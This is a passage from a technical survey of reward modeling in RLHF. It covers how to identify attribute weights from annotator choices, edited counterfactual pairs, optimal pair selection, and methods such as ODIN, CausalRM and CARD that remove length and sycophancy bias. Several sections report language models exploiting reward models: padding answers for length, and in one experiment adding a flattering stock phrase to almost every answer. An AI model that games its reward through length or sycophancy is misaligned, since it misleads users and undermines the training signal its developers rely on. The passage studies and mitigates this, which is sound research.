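for every response, with constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high overall score ensures a respectable average over the attributes. But any two weighted sums of bounded features satisfy an inequality of this form if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the guarantee has force only when $\varepsilon$ is small. It also concerns the average. A medical answer with scores of (0, 4, 4) has a higher average than one with (3, 2, 2), despite having no faithfulness at all.

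Joint training does not force the overall score to be a sum of the attribute scores, so a developer can look for missing attributes by regressing the overall score on the attribute scores and examining the residuals. If the residuals are large and tend to be higher for answers with warnings, for example, the list of rated attributes probably omits caution. If they are small, the list may be complete, or a missing attribute may have influenced how annotators rated the listed ones (a halo effect).

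### Written reasons

Annotators' reasons can reveal attributes that nobody thought to put on a rating form. They also help with the naming problem, because annotators write about accuracy and clarity rather than their sum and difference. For measured attributes, a truthful reason also gives information about the weights. In the first section, many labels on the pair A and B were still consistent with weights of (2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.5, 0). Suppose annotators who choose A always name the attribute that contributed most to their choice. They would name faithfulness under either of the first two sets of weights, competence under the third, and A's plainer style under the fourth.

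Asking annotators for the reasons behind their choices on varied pairs would narrow the possibilities further. If faithfulness had a weight of 2 and competence a weight of 1, annotators would switch from naming faithfulness to naming competence when the preferred answer's lead in competence reached twice its lead in faithfulness. The switching point would show the ratio of the weights, even if annotators didn't rate how strongly they preferred the answer.

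The reasons that real annotators give are less complete. Annotators will not mention an attribute on which the two answers are equal, however much they value it. They may also leave out reasons they consider obvious or prefer not to admit, such as being swayed by bold text. Where reasons are optional, as in MedArena, most choices may come without one.

Annotators can sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. An annotator influenced by the order of two answers could likewise point to a real difference in wording that played no part in her choice. A model trained to predict her explanation would then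 learn what sounds like a good reason.

Annotators' reasons can still be useful despite these errors, because a conflict between reasons and choices can be informative. Suppose the hurried annotator from the first section, whose choices give a large weight to fluency, writes that she chose the more accurate answer. She may want accuracy and use fluency to judge it, or she may like fluent answers and think accuracy is a more respectable reason. Her existing labels fit both explanations. If she says she rejected an answer because of a wrong dose, a developer can test this by correcting only the dose and asking her to choose again.

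## Building pairs that differ in one component

Correcting only the dose creates a counterfactual pair, which is a response and an edited copy meant to differ in one attribute. If the copy is one point more faithful and otherwise the same, annotators with weights of (2, 1, 1) choose it 88% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 2, which equals the faithfulness weight regardless of how often faithful answers are also fluent in ordinary data.

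Ordinary preference data contain few pairs that differ in only one component. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. They recommend that developers generate pairs of responses that differ in one underlying attribute, instead of relying on whatever users happen to produce.

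### Edits, planned combinations and random assignment

Suppose faithfulness, fluency and competence each have two levels, low and high, one point apart. Three edits of the same answer, each raising a different attribute, give three independent differences. If the reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, these differences determine all three weights.

If the attributes can interact, three differences are too few. Three two-level attributes have eight combinations, and each could have its own reward. Comparisons can't determine a constant added to all eight rewards, so seven unknowns remain. These are three separate effects, three interactions between two attributes, and one interaction among all three. Seven comparisons are enough to determine these unknowns if the comparisons link all eight answers.

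A factorial design deliberately covers every combination, so a developer would write all eight answers. If the answers are the corners of a cube, its twelve edges are counterfactual pairs, four for each attribute. Suppose the reward includes the earlier interaction, ½ × faithfulness × fluency, and fluency is 1 for a clumsy answer and 2 for a fluent one. An extra point of faithfulness then adds 2.5 to the reward for a clumsy answer and 3 for a fluent one. Three edits of one clumsy answer would show only the 2.5-point increase.

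Developers can also use the twelve pairs to test the model. A weighted sum has only three weights to fit twelve log-odds, so the results can deviate from it in nine independent ways. Five of these would show that the choices don't come from a single score, and the other four would show interactions between attributes. However, each new attribute doubles the number of combinations, and ten attributes have 1,024. Developers can write a planned fraction of them, but they must then assume that some interactions are absent.

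When attributes interact, a single figure for faithfulness has to be an average. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a measure that averages an attribute's effect on choices over a distribution of the other attributes, which the analyst picks. Averaging rewards in the same way gives 2.75 if clumsy and fluent answers are equally common, and 2.95 if 90% of answers are fluent. Two teams that pick different distributions could therefore correctly report different figures for the same annotators.

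Randomly assigning prompts to annotators removes the confounding that arises when people write their own prompts. But it doesn't change the answers, so it can't separate two attributes whose differences within each pair are always equal. Even if the answers are edited perfectly, showing them only to specialists reveals only the specialists' weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend also balancing the edited attributes across groups of users.

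### Choosing the most informative pairs

A developer who can afford only a few thousand labels also has to decide which pairs deserve them. Statisticians use the information matrix, which summarises how precisely a set of labels would determine the weights. A label contributes more when the two responses differ more and when the annotator's choice is harder to predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for Bradley–Terry comparisons:

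$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $d_i$ is the attribute difference of pair $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the annotator chooses the first response. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of this matrix, which minimizes the size of the joint confidence region for the weights. The determinant is zero if the differences fail the spanning condition.

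The most informative pairs may differ in more than one attribute. The table compares two designs for annotators with weights of (2, 1, 1). Both designs use 1,000 labels for each of three pairs.

| Attribute differences (faithfulness, fluency, competence) | Standard error, faithfulness | Standard error, fluency | Standard error, competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
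| (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 1) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The second design estimates the faithfulness weight much more precisely and the others slightly more precisely. In the first design, 88% of annotators agree on the faithfulness pair, so each label adds little information. The second design sets faithfulness against fluency, which lowers agreement to 73%, and it uses all three comparisons to estimate every weight. Its determinant is four times as large. However, the second design assumes the reward is a sum, whereas the result for a single-attribute pair is easy to interpret even if attributes interact.

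The formula uses choice probabilities, which depend on the weights the developer is trying to find. A common solution is active selection, in which the developer labels a batch, updates the estimates and uses them to choose the next batch. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) calls D-optimal design particularly popular for choosing preference pairs, though some versions fix the allocation in advance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead keeps a probabilistic estimate of each response's quality and uses it to select the next pairs. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that choose the annotator together with the comparison, and caution that optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

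Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight methods for selecting which comparisons to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and text representations from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method picked 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a random sample of 20,000. D-optimal selection and a variant that accounts for earlier labels ranked new responses best and gave the most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment did not test how the methods perform when human labels are inconsistent.

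Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for their effect on the final language model. For direct preference optimization, their criterion gives more weight to errors that would change the trained model's behaviour more. They prove that, up to constant factors, this criterion determines both how well the method performs and how well any method could perform. In one experiment, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the responses annotators had originally chosen. The model won more often than one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

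These results concern the total reward and the language models trained on it. Shen, Sun and Ton apply the formula to a reward model's internal numbers, so their design makes the coefficients on those numbers more precise but doesn't identify the reward components. To estimate the weight of faithfulness, a developer would have to apply the formula to differences in attribute scores. The developer would also need suitable pairs to choose from. Han and colleagues note that if the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions cannot be learned however many comparisons annotators make. In the medical example, selection can't separate fluency from competence if no available answer is high on one and low on the other.

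### Crome: edits with labels attached

Language models can write the answers needed for these pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use edited answers to train reward models that depend less on superficial features. Their method, Crome, starts with a question and two answers from UltraFeedback. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that ought to determine quality for that question, such as factuality or relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version automatically counts as preferred.

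Crome also uses pairs whose differences should not matter. It takes two answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Because neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences in style. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicts wrongly or with low confidence, and train on them together with the original data.

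The table shows RewardBench results for reward models based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained either to compare two responses directly or to score each one with Bradley–Terry. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Training method | Direct comparison | Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

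Much of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where accuracy in direct comparison rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, Crome's Bradley–Terry model did worse than RRM (65.8% against 69.2%). The improvement didn't depend entirely on a powerful editor. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits, accuracy in direct comparison was still 85.2%.

Crome does not recover annotators' weights, because no annotator judges the edited pairs. Labelling the more faithful version as the winner shows that faithfulness has a positive weight, but not how large that weight is. If that version always wins, a Bradley–Terry fit increases the reward difference as far as the training settings allow, whether the true weight is 2 or 0.2. The list of attributes also reflects a judgement about what should matter. If the list omits fluency, the tie labels would train the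 reward model to give fluency less weight, even though clinicians in the medical example give it a weight of 1.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a recovery result for an idealised version of the method. In this version, attributes are either present or absent, the true reward depends on a few attributes and their pairwise interactions, and each edit flips exactly one attribute. Under these conditions, the estimation error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes, so a developer doesn't need to list all the irrelevant ones. The proof also assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one, though they acknowledge that language models make imperfect edits.

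### When an edit changes something else

Suppose an edit meant to raise faithfulness by one point also tidies the prose and raises fluency by 0.3. The reward difference is then

$$2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.3 = 2.3$$

instead of 2. Annotators choose the edited answer 91% of the time instead of 88%, and more labels only make the wrong figure more precise. The same slip matters more for smaller weights. An edit of competence would measure 1.3 instead of 1, an error of 30%.

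If someone scores the fluency of both versions, the developer can correct the error. The pair gives the equation faithfulness weight + 0.3 × fluency weight = 2.3. If a second pair shows that the fluency weight is 1, the developer can subtract 0.3 and recover the faithfulness weight of 2. An edit therefore doesn't have to be perfect if its side effects are known. Changes that nobody thinks to measure, such as a more confident tone, are harder to correct.

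Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, try to cancel these side effects without listing them. A language model rewrites a response to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. The method compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If the model always corrects typos, for example, neither rewrite has typos, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

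Whether the method works depends on how rewriting affects the other attributes. In the table, the first rewrite raises faithfulness by one point and the second lowers it again.

| Effect of rewriting on fluency | Original against first rewrite | First rewrite against second |
|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite ends up 0.3 above the original | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Every rewrite adds another 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Fluency rises by 0.3 with faithfulness and falls back with it | 2.3 | 2.3 |

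Only the first row meets the method's first assumption, that the side effects follow the same distribution whichever way the attribute changes. The second assumption is that the attributes changed by accident contribute to the reward separately from the rest. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect when both assumptions hold, but they don't claim that all rewrites meet them.

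One test of the method measured how much a reward model's score depends on whether a film review begins with a vowel, an effect that should be close to zero. Typos were added only to the reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change whether it began with a vowel, and rewrote the result to change it back. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as typos became more common, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

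Reber and colleagues also used the method on leading reward models. Length appeared to have a much larger effect when they simply compared long and short answers than when they used rewrites, so much of the apparent effect probably came from other differences between those answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. However, these experiments measured the preferences of reward models, so a developer who wanted to find clinicians' weights would have to show the two rewrites to clinicians.

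### Attributes linked by meaning

Some attributes often occur together but don't have to. People who know a medical field may also write better about it, but someone who doesn't know the field can easily write a fluent answer. A design that includes such answers can separate fluency from competence.

Faithfulness and competence are harder to separate, because correcting a dose to match the guideline also removes a mistake a competent writer wouldn't make. If the correction raises faithfulness by 1 and competence by 0.5, the measured difference is 2.5. A more careful editor couldn't bring it down to 2, because getting doses right is part of what people mean by competence. Rewriting twice wouldn't help either, because reversing the correction lowers both attributes again.

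Other edits may still separate the two. An answer can follow the guideline exactly but misuse a technical term, and an expert can give a sound answer based on a newer guideline than the one supplied. Pairs built from such answers would provide the missing differences. But for completeness and brevity, there may be no suitable text. If a question asks for twelve contraindications, no ten-word answer can list them all. Latent positivity then fails under any design, because no answer can have both properties.

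The definition of an attribute can also create the link. Suppose raters define competence as faithfulness plus professional skill, with the same reward weights of (2, 1, 1). The reward becomes

$$2 \times \text{faithfulness} + \text{fluency} + (\text{faithfulness} + \text{skill}) = 3 \times \text{faithfulness} + \text{fluency} + \text{skill}$$

The weight of faithfulness is 2 if competence stays fixed and 3 if skill stays fixed. Improving faithfulness while keeping competence fixed would mean making the writer less skilled by the same amount, which is probably not what a developer intends. Reber and colleagues similarly note that asking the editor for a more helpful answer can change different attributes than asking for one with more relevant information.

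In the dose example, a hospital deciding whether to check its answers against guidelines would want the total effect of a correction, 2.5. A hospital that plans to change the weights of separate components would want 2, and would have to define competence so that the two components can vary independently.

### Artificial pairs and ordinary judgements

People may judge edited answers differently from natural ones. A clinician is more likely to notice a wrong dose when it is the only difference between two answers than when there are many. In Xing's model, attention could be 1 for edited pairs and 0.5 for natural ones, so the faithfulness weight would appear to be 2 in an experiment with edited pairs and 1 in an experiment with natural pairs. Edited pairs would therefore measure what clinicians value more accurately, but would be less accurate for predicting what they would choose in ordinary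 use.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (0.36). Further training on edited pairs in which the exaggerated version lost reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%.

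Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models chose the list version of an edited pair 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so people usually preferred lists too. The researchers also examined a sample of the reward models' training data, which contained unedited responses. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

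The results for jargon are less consistent. Reward models scored the jargon version of an edited pair higher much more often than people preferred it, and their ranking differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs. In the unedited data, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Even if people liked jargon less in the edited pairs, that would not prove that editing changed their judgements, because the prompts and annotators were also different. Natural answers with jargon may also have had better content, a confound that editing is meant to remove.

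The edits may also have been more extreme than natural answers. In one example, a plain sentence about blood pressure and weight became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Annotators might like a few technical terms but dislike a sentence full of them. Both sets of results would then be correct, each for a different amount of technical language. A developer could test this by asking the same annotators to judge natural answers and edits of several strengths for the same prompts, then checking whether one set of weights predicts both sets of judgments.

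## Separating out an unwanted component such as length

Developers often have to work with an existing dataset because they can't collect new pairs or edit old ones. They suspect that answers with more of one easily observed attribute, usually length, win too often. Another common suspect is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users regardless of the facts. They want to remove the suspected attribute's share of the reward and keep the rest.

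This asks for less than recovering every component. Suppose the reward behind annotators' choices of medical answers is

reward = quality + 0.2 × length

where length is in hundreds of words and quality is the weighted sum of faithfulness, fluency and competence. A developer who only wants to remove length doesn't have to divide quality into its three parts, so mixing them is harmless. The only unknown is how much of the reward belongs to length.

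People's choices alone don't determine how to split a total reward between length and everything else, because adding a multiple of length to one part and subtracting it from the other leaves every prediction unchanged. The same problem arises with any division of a total reward, so each method needs a further assumption to choose among the possible splits.

### Removing the correlation with length

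*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential method. It trains a reward model with two heads, one for length and one for quality, whose summed outputs have to predict annotators' choices. Training pushes the length head's output to correlate as strongly as possible with response length, and the quality head's output to have no correlation with it. A further penalty pushes the two heads' coefficients towards perpendicular directions. The language model then trains on the quality head's output alone.

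If the length head is a straight-line function of length and the quality head is exactly uncorrelated with length, the split of a given total is unique up to a constant. The reward that the method removes per unit of length is the slope from regressing the total on length:

$$b = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{reward}, \text{length})}{\text{Var}(\text{length})} = 0.2 + \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{quality}, \text{length})}{\text{Var}(\text{length})}$$

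This equals the correct value, 0.2, only if quality and length are uncorrelated.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,065 comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, eight college students preferred language models trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

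ODIN's reward model still favoured longer answers within pairs. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. These accuracies imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN did so in about 73%. Some of these longer answers may have been better, but the near-zero correlation does not show this pattern.

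One possible explanation is that the training penalty measures correlation across different prompts, while adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect the comparisons. Suppose half the questions get answers of 100 and 200 words, the other half get answers of 300 and 400 words, and annotators choose the longer answer two thirds of the time. If the first two answers score 1 and 2, and the other two score 0.56 and 1.56, the scores have no correlation with length among either the chosen or the rejected answers, but the longer answer in every pair still scores 1 point higher. Measuring the correlation between differences in score and differences in length within pairs would avoid this problem.

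### Removing all dependence on length

Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. A score that peaks at 300 words and falls equally on both sides can be uncorrelated with length while still depending on it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that a response would keep its score if the unwanted attribute had been different. They argue that learning this directly would take counterfactual examples, such as a half-length version of an existing response, which are very hard to write. They therefore require the score to be statistically independent of the attribute instead. Their method sorts responses into bins by length, measures how much the distribution of scores differs between bins (using maximum mean discrepancy), and adds that difference to the training loss.

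The underlying assumption is that the part of the text unaffected by length is also statistically independent of length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, even under this assumption, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Many scoring functions are independent of length, including one that gives every response the same score. Fitting the model to the preference data selects among them, and the strength of the penalty determines how much accuracy the model gives up for independence.

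They also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. The difference is clear in their sycophancy experiment, which added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. A score of 1 for chosen answers and 0 for rejected ones does not depend on the phrase, but it would average 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for answers without it. The unconditional version would therefore penalize this score, while the conditional version would not.

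After reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. That share fell to 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one. The experiment is a limited test of sycophancy. It measured how often the model used a stock phrase, and the user's suggested answer was always correct, so it could not show whether the model would agree with false claims.

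The conditional version of the penalty removes only the relationship between score and length within the chosen answers and within the rejected answers. If annotators choose long answers because they are long, the chosen group contains more long answers, and the model can still score long answers higher on average.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered film reviews so that every positive review in the training data involved one concept, such as music. They then measured how accurately the trained language models classified reviews as positive or negative, and how strongly the concept biased the models. The table averages their results over three concepts.

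| Reward model | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept | Average size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| Unconditional penalty | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Conditional penalty | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias the most but lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points. On restaurant reviews, it reduced bias and raised accuracy to at least 97%, so its effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

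Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that maximum mean discrepancy penalties can force similar scores onto groups of responses that really differ. Their method, DIR, penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the reward model's internal summary of both responses and an attribute of the pair, such as which response is longer. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when two variables are independent. Because DIR uses pairs of responses, a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt can't hide a preference for length. They applied the method to response length, sycophancy and formatting.

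Making a reward model completely independent of length would limit how well it could match the annotators. If its predictions contained no information about which answer was longer, and the answers appeared in random order, it would favour the longer answer in exactly half the pairs. On data like ODIN's, where annotators chose the longer answer 66% of the time, the model would have to disagree with them on at least 16% of pairs. This disagreement would be an improvement if the annotators' preference for longer answers were pure bias, but a loss if the longer answers were better.

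### Methods that don't name the unwanted attribute

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both the prompt and the response. A general preference for length would belong to the prompt-free part. The paper reports that when the prompt was replaced with an unrelated one, a high-performing reward model often kept roughly the same reward difference between two responses.

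Any function of the response could move from one part to the other, so Mao and colleagues add a rule. Once the prompt-free difference has been subtracted, the remaining reward must on average favour neither response. Writing $\Delta r(x)$ for the total reward difference on prompt $x$, $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ for its prompt-free part and $\sigma$ for the Bradley–Terry curve, the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}\big)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

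The average is over the prompts that could have produced this pair of responses. Increasing $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$ always lowers the left-hand side, so exactly one value satisfies the rule, and a simple search finds it.

That value depends on the distribution of prompts. Suppose one answer's reward is 3 higher than another's on the first of two prompts and 1 higher on the second. If the prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free difference is 2. If the first prompt accounts for 90% of cases, the difference is 2.8, although the reward model has not changed.

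The prompt-free part can also include qualities that a developer wants to keep. In the medical example, fluency is largely prompt-free, while faithfulness depends on the guideline in the prompt. Discarding the prompt-free part would therefore remove fluency as well as any general preference for length. Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part only to schedule training. The model trains first on pairs with small prompt-free differences, and the other pairs return to the pool for later.

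*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which also needs no measure of the unwanted attribute. It divides the model's internal representation of a response into two sets of variables and calculates the reward from the first set only. A separate network learns to predict annotators' choices from the second set, while training changes that set to make the prediction fail. The two sets together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation, and a penalty limits how much information the first set can hold.

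This separates what helps predict choices from what doesn't, whether or not the reasons behind those choices are good. If annotators favour longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training encourages keeping it in the first set. The paper's uniqueness result, described earlier, relies on data from several environments, but the training objective includes no environment labels.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with an artificial bias. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training on unmodified data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. But the phrase predicted choices well in training, so the division into two sets doesn't explain why it had so little effect on CausalRM. The limit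 on information may explain much of the result, since an earlier method with such a limit but no division lost only 4.0 points.

### Recovering what is independent of a surrogate

Ng and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for when the developer observes a surrogate for the unwanted attribute, such as response length or the presence of a phrase. (Their other theorem, discussed earlier, uses differences between annotators.) They assume that hidden factors generate the text through an invertible function, so the text fully determines the factors. Factors that depend statistically on the surrogate count as unwanted, and the rest count as wanted.

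The theorem applies to a model with this structure that exactly matches the joint distribution of texts and surrogate values. If the surrogate takes at least two values and influences the unwanted factors enough, the model recovers the wanted factors up to an invertible transformation. The recovered factors may be mixed with each other, but not with the unwanted ones. A developer can then fit a reward to them using ordinary comparisons.

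"Enough influence" means that any set of factor values that restricts the unwanted factors has a different probability for at least two values of the surrogate. The proof that the recovered variables don't depend on the unwanted factors is by contradiction. If they did, some event defined by the recovered variables would restrict an unwanted factor, so its probability would change with the surrogate. But the recovered variables are independent of the surrogate, so any event defined by them has the same probability at every surrogate value.

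The condition is much stronger than the phrase "at least two values" suggests. Suppose the surrogate records whether the prompt asked for a brief or a detailed answer. Among brief-answer prompts, 50% of answers are short, 30% medium and 20% long. Among detailed-answer prompts, 20% are short, 30% medium and 50% long. Because the medium share is 30% in both groups, a variable that records whether an answer has medium length is independent of the surrogate, although it depends on length.

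When length is continuous and the surrogate has two values, such an event always exists, because we can combine a range of short lengths with a range of long ones so that the total probabilities match. Lyapunov's theorem on vector measures extends this to any finite number of surrogate values. Taken literally, the condition therefore requires a surrogate with infinitely many values, such as a continuous score.

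Ng and colleagues' practical method, CARD, first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few hidden variables and learns to rebuild the text from them. CARD lets the distribution of only one group of these variables change with the surrogate, and uses a penalty to push the other group towards independence from it. It then discards the first group and trains a small reward model on the second.

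On synthetic data with a two-valued surrogate, the true and recovered factors predicted each other with a mean R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). Ng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation. In this simulation, the wanted factors could influence the unwanted ones, so variables that mixed the two might still predict the wanted factors fairly well.

They also tested CARD on text, with two biases added to the training data. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They then varied how often these associations held in the test data. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the variations.

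| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Invariance penalty of Wang and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only trained model to beat random scores on both tests, though not by much. Most of its advantage on concept bias may not come from removing the unwanted variables. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on both groups of variables, its worst-case accuracy was 0.55, which is 24 points higher than the ordinary model's, compared with 29 points higher for CARD. Removing the unwanted group had a clearer effect on the average bias measure, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

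The experiments used two small language models, BERT (2018) to read the texts and GPT-2 (2019) to rebuild them. The unwanted attributes were also artificial and easy to detect. A fixed phrase can be added to any answer without changing its content, which isn't true of length.

### When better answers are longer

Suppose a medical question asks for contraindications. Answers that list more of them are better and usually longer. Let quality be a completeness score spread evenly from 0 to 2 among 200-word answers and from 1 to 5 among 600-word answers. Quality then rises by an average of 0.5 per hundred words. Annotators also add 0.2 per hundred words for length itself, so the total reward rises by an average of 0.7 per hundred words.

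Consider a 200-word answer with a completeness of 2 and a 600-word answer with a completeness of 4.

| Score | Short answer | Long answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2.4 | 5.2 | Which answer do annotators tend to choose? |
| Correlation with length removed | 1.0 | 1.0 | Is this answer better than the average for its length? |
| All dependence on length removed | 100th percentile | 75th percentile | Where does this answer rank among answers of its length? |
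| Length removed, completeness held fixed | 2 | 4 | How good is the content, however many words it takes? |

Removing the correlation with length subtracts 0.7 per hundred words, including the 0.5 due to real quality, so the two answers tie. Removing all dependence on length requires scores to have the same distribution at both lengths. If more complete answers must still score higher at each length, the score can depend only on an answer's percentile among answers of the same length, and the short answer wins. A language model trained on either score would have no incentive to write the longer answer, even though it is more complete. Only the last score subtracts the correct 0.2 per hundred words.

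Ng and colleagues' theorem does not avoid this problem when length is the surrogate. Under their definition, completeness is an unwanted factor because it depends statistically on length, so perfect recovery would remove completeness from the reward.

Sycophancy raises the same difficulty. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them are usually correct, so a score independent of agreement would have to reward correctness less. The developer's real concern is whether agreeing with the user would raise an answer's score if its accuracy stayed the same.

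*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a definition of this kind for demographic details in prompts. It requires the model's task-relevant behaviour to stay the same when those details change and all other content is preserved. The equivalent for length would be to compare two answers that have the same content but different word counts. Edited pairs or a better surrogate could supply that comparison. For example, a developer could randomly ask the language model to write some answers more wordily without adding information. If the model complied, the instruction would affect length but not completeness, so completeness would count as a wanted factor.

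Both remedies need new responses. With data already collected, the developer can score each response for completeness and regress annotators' choices on completeness and length. If the two vary separately and the regression omits nothing relevant, it estimates the length weight as 0.2. But the developer then has to measure completeness, which is wanted, as well as length, which is not.
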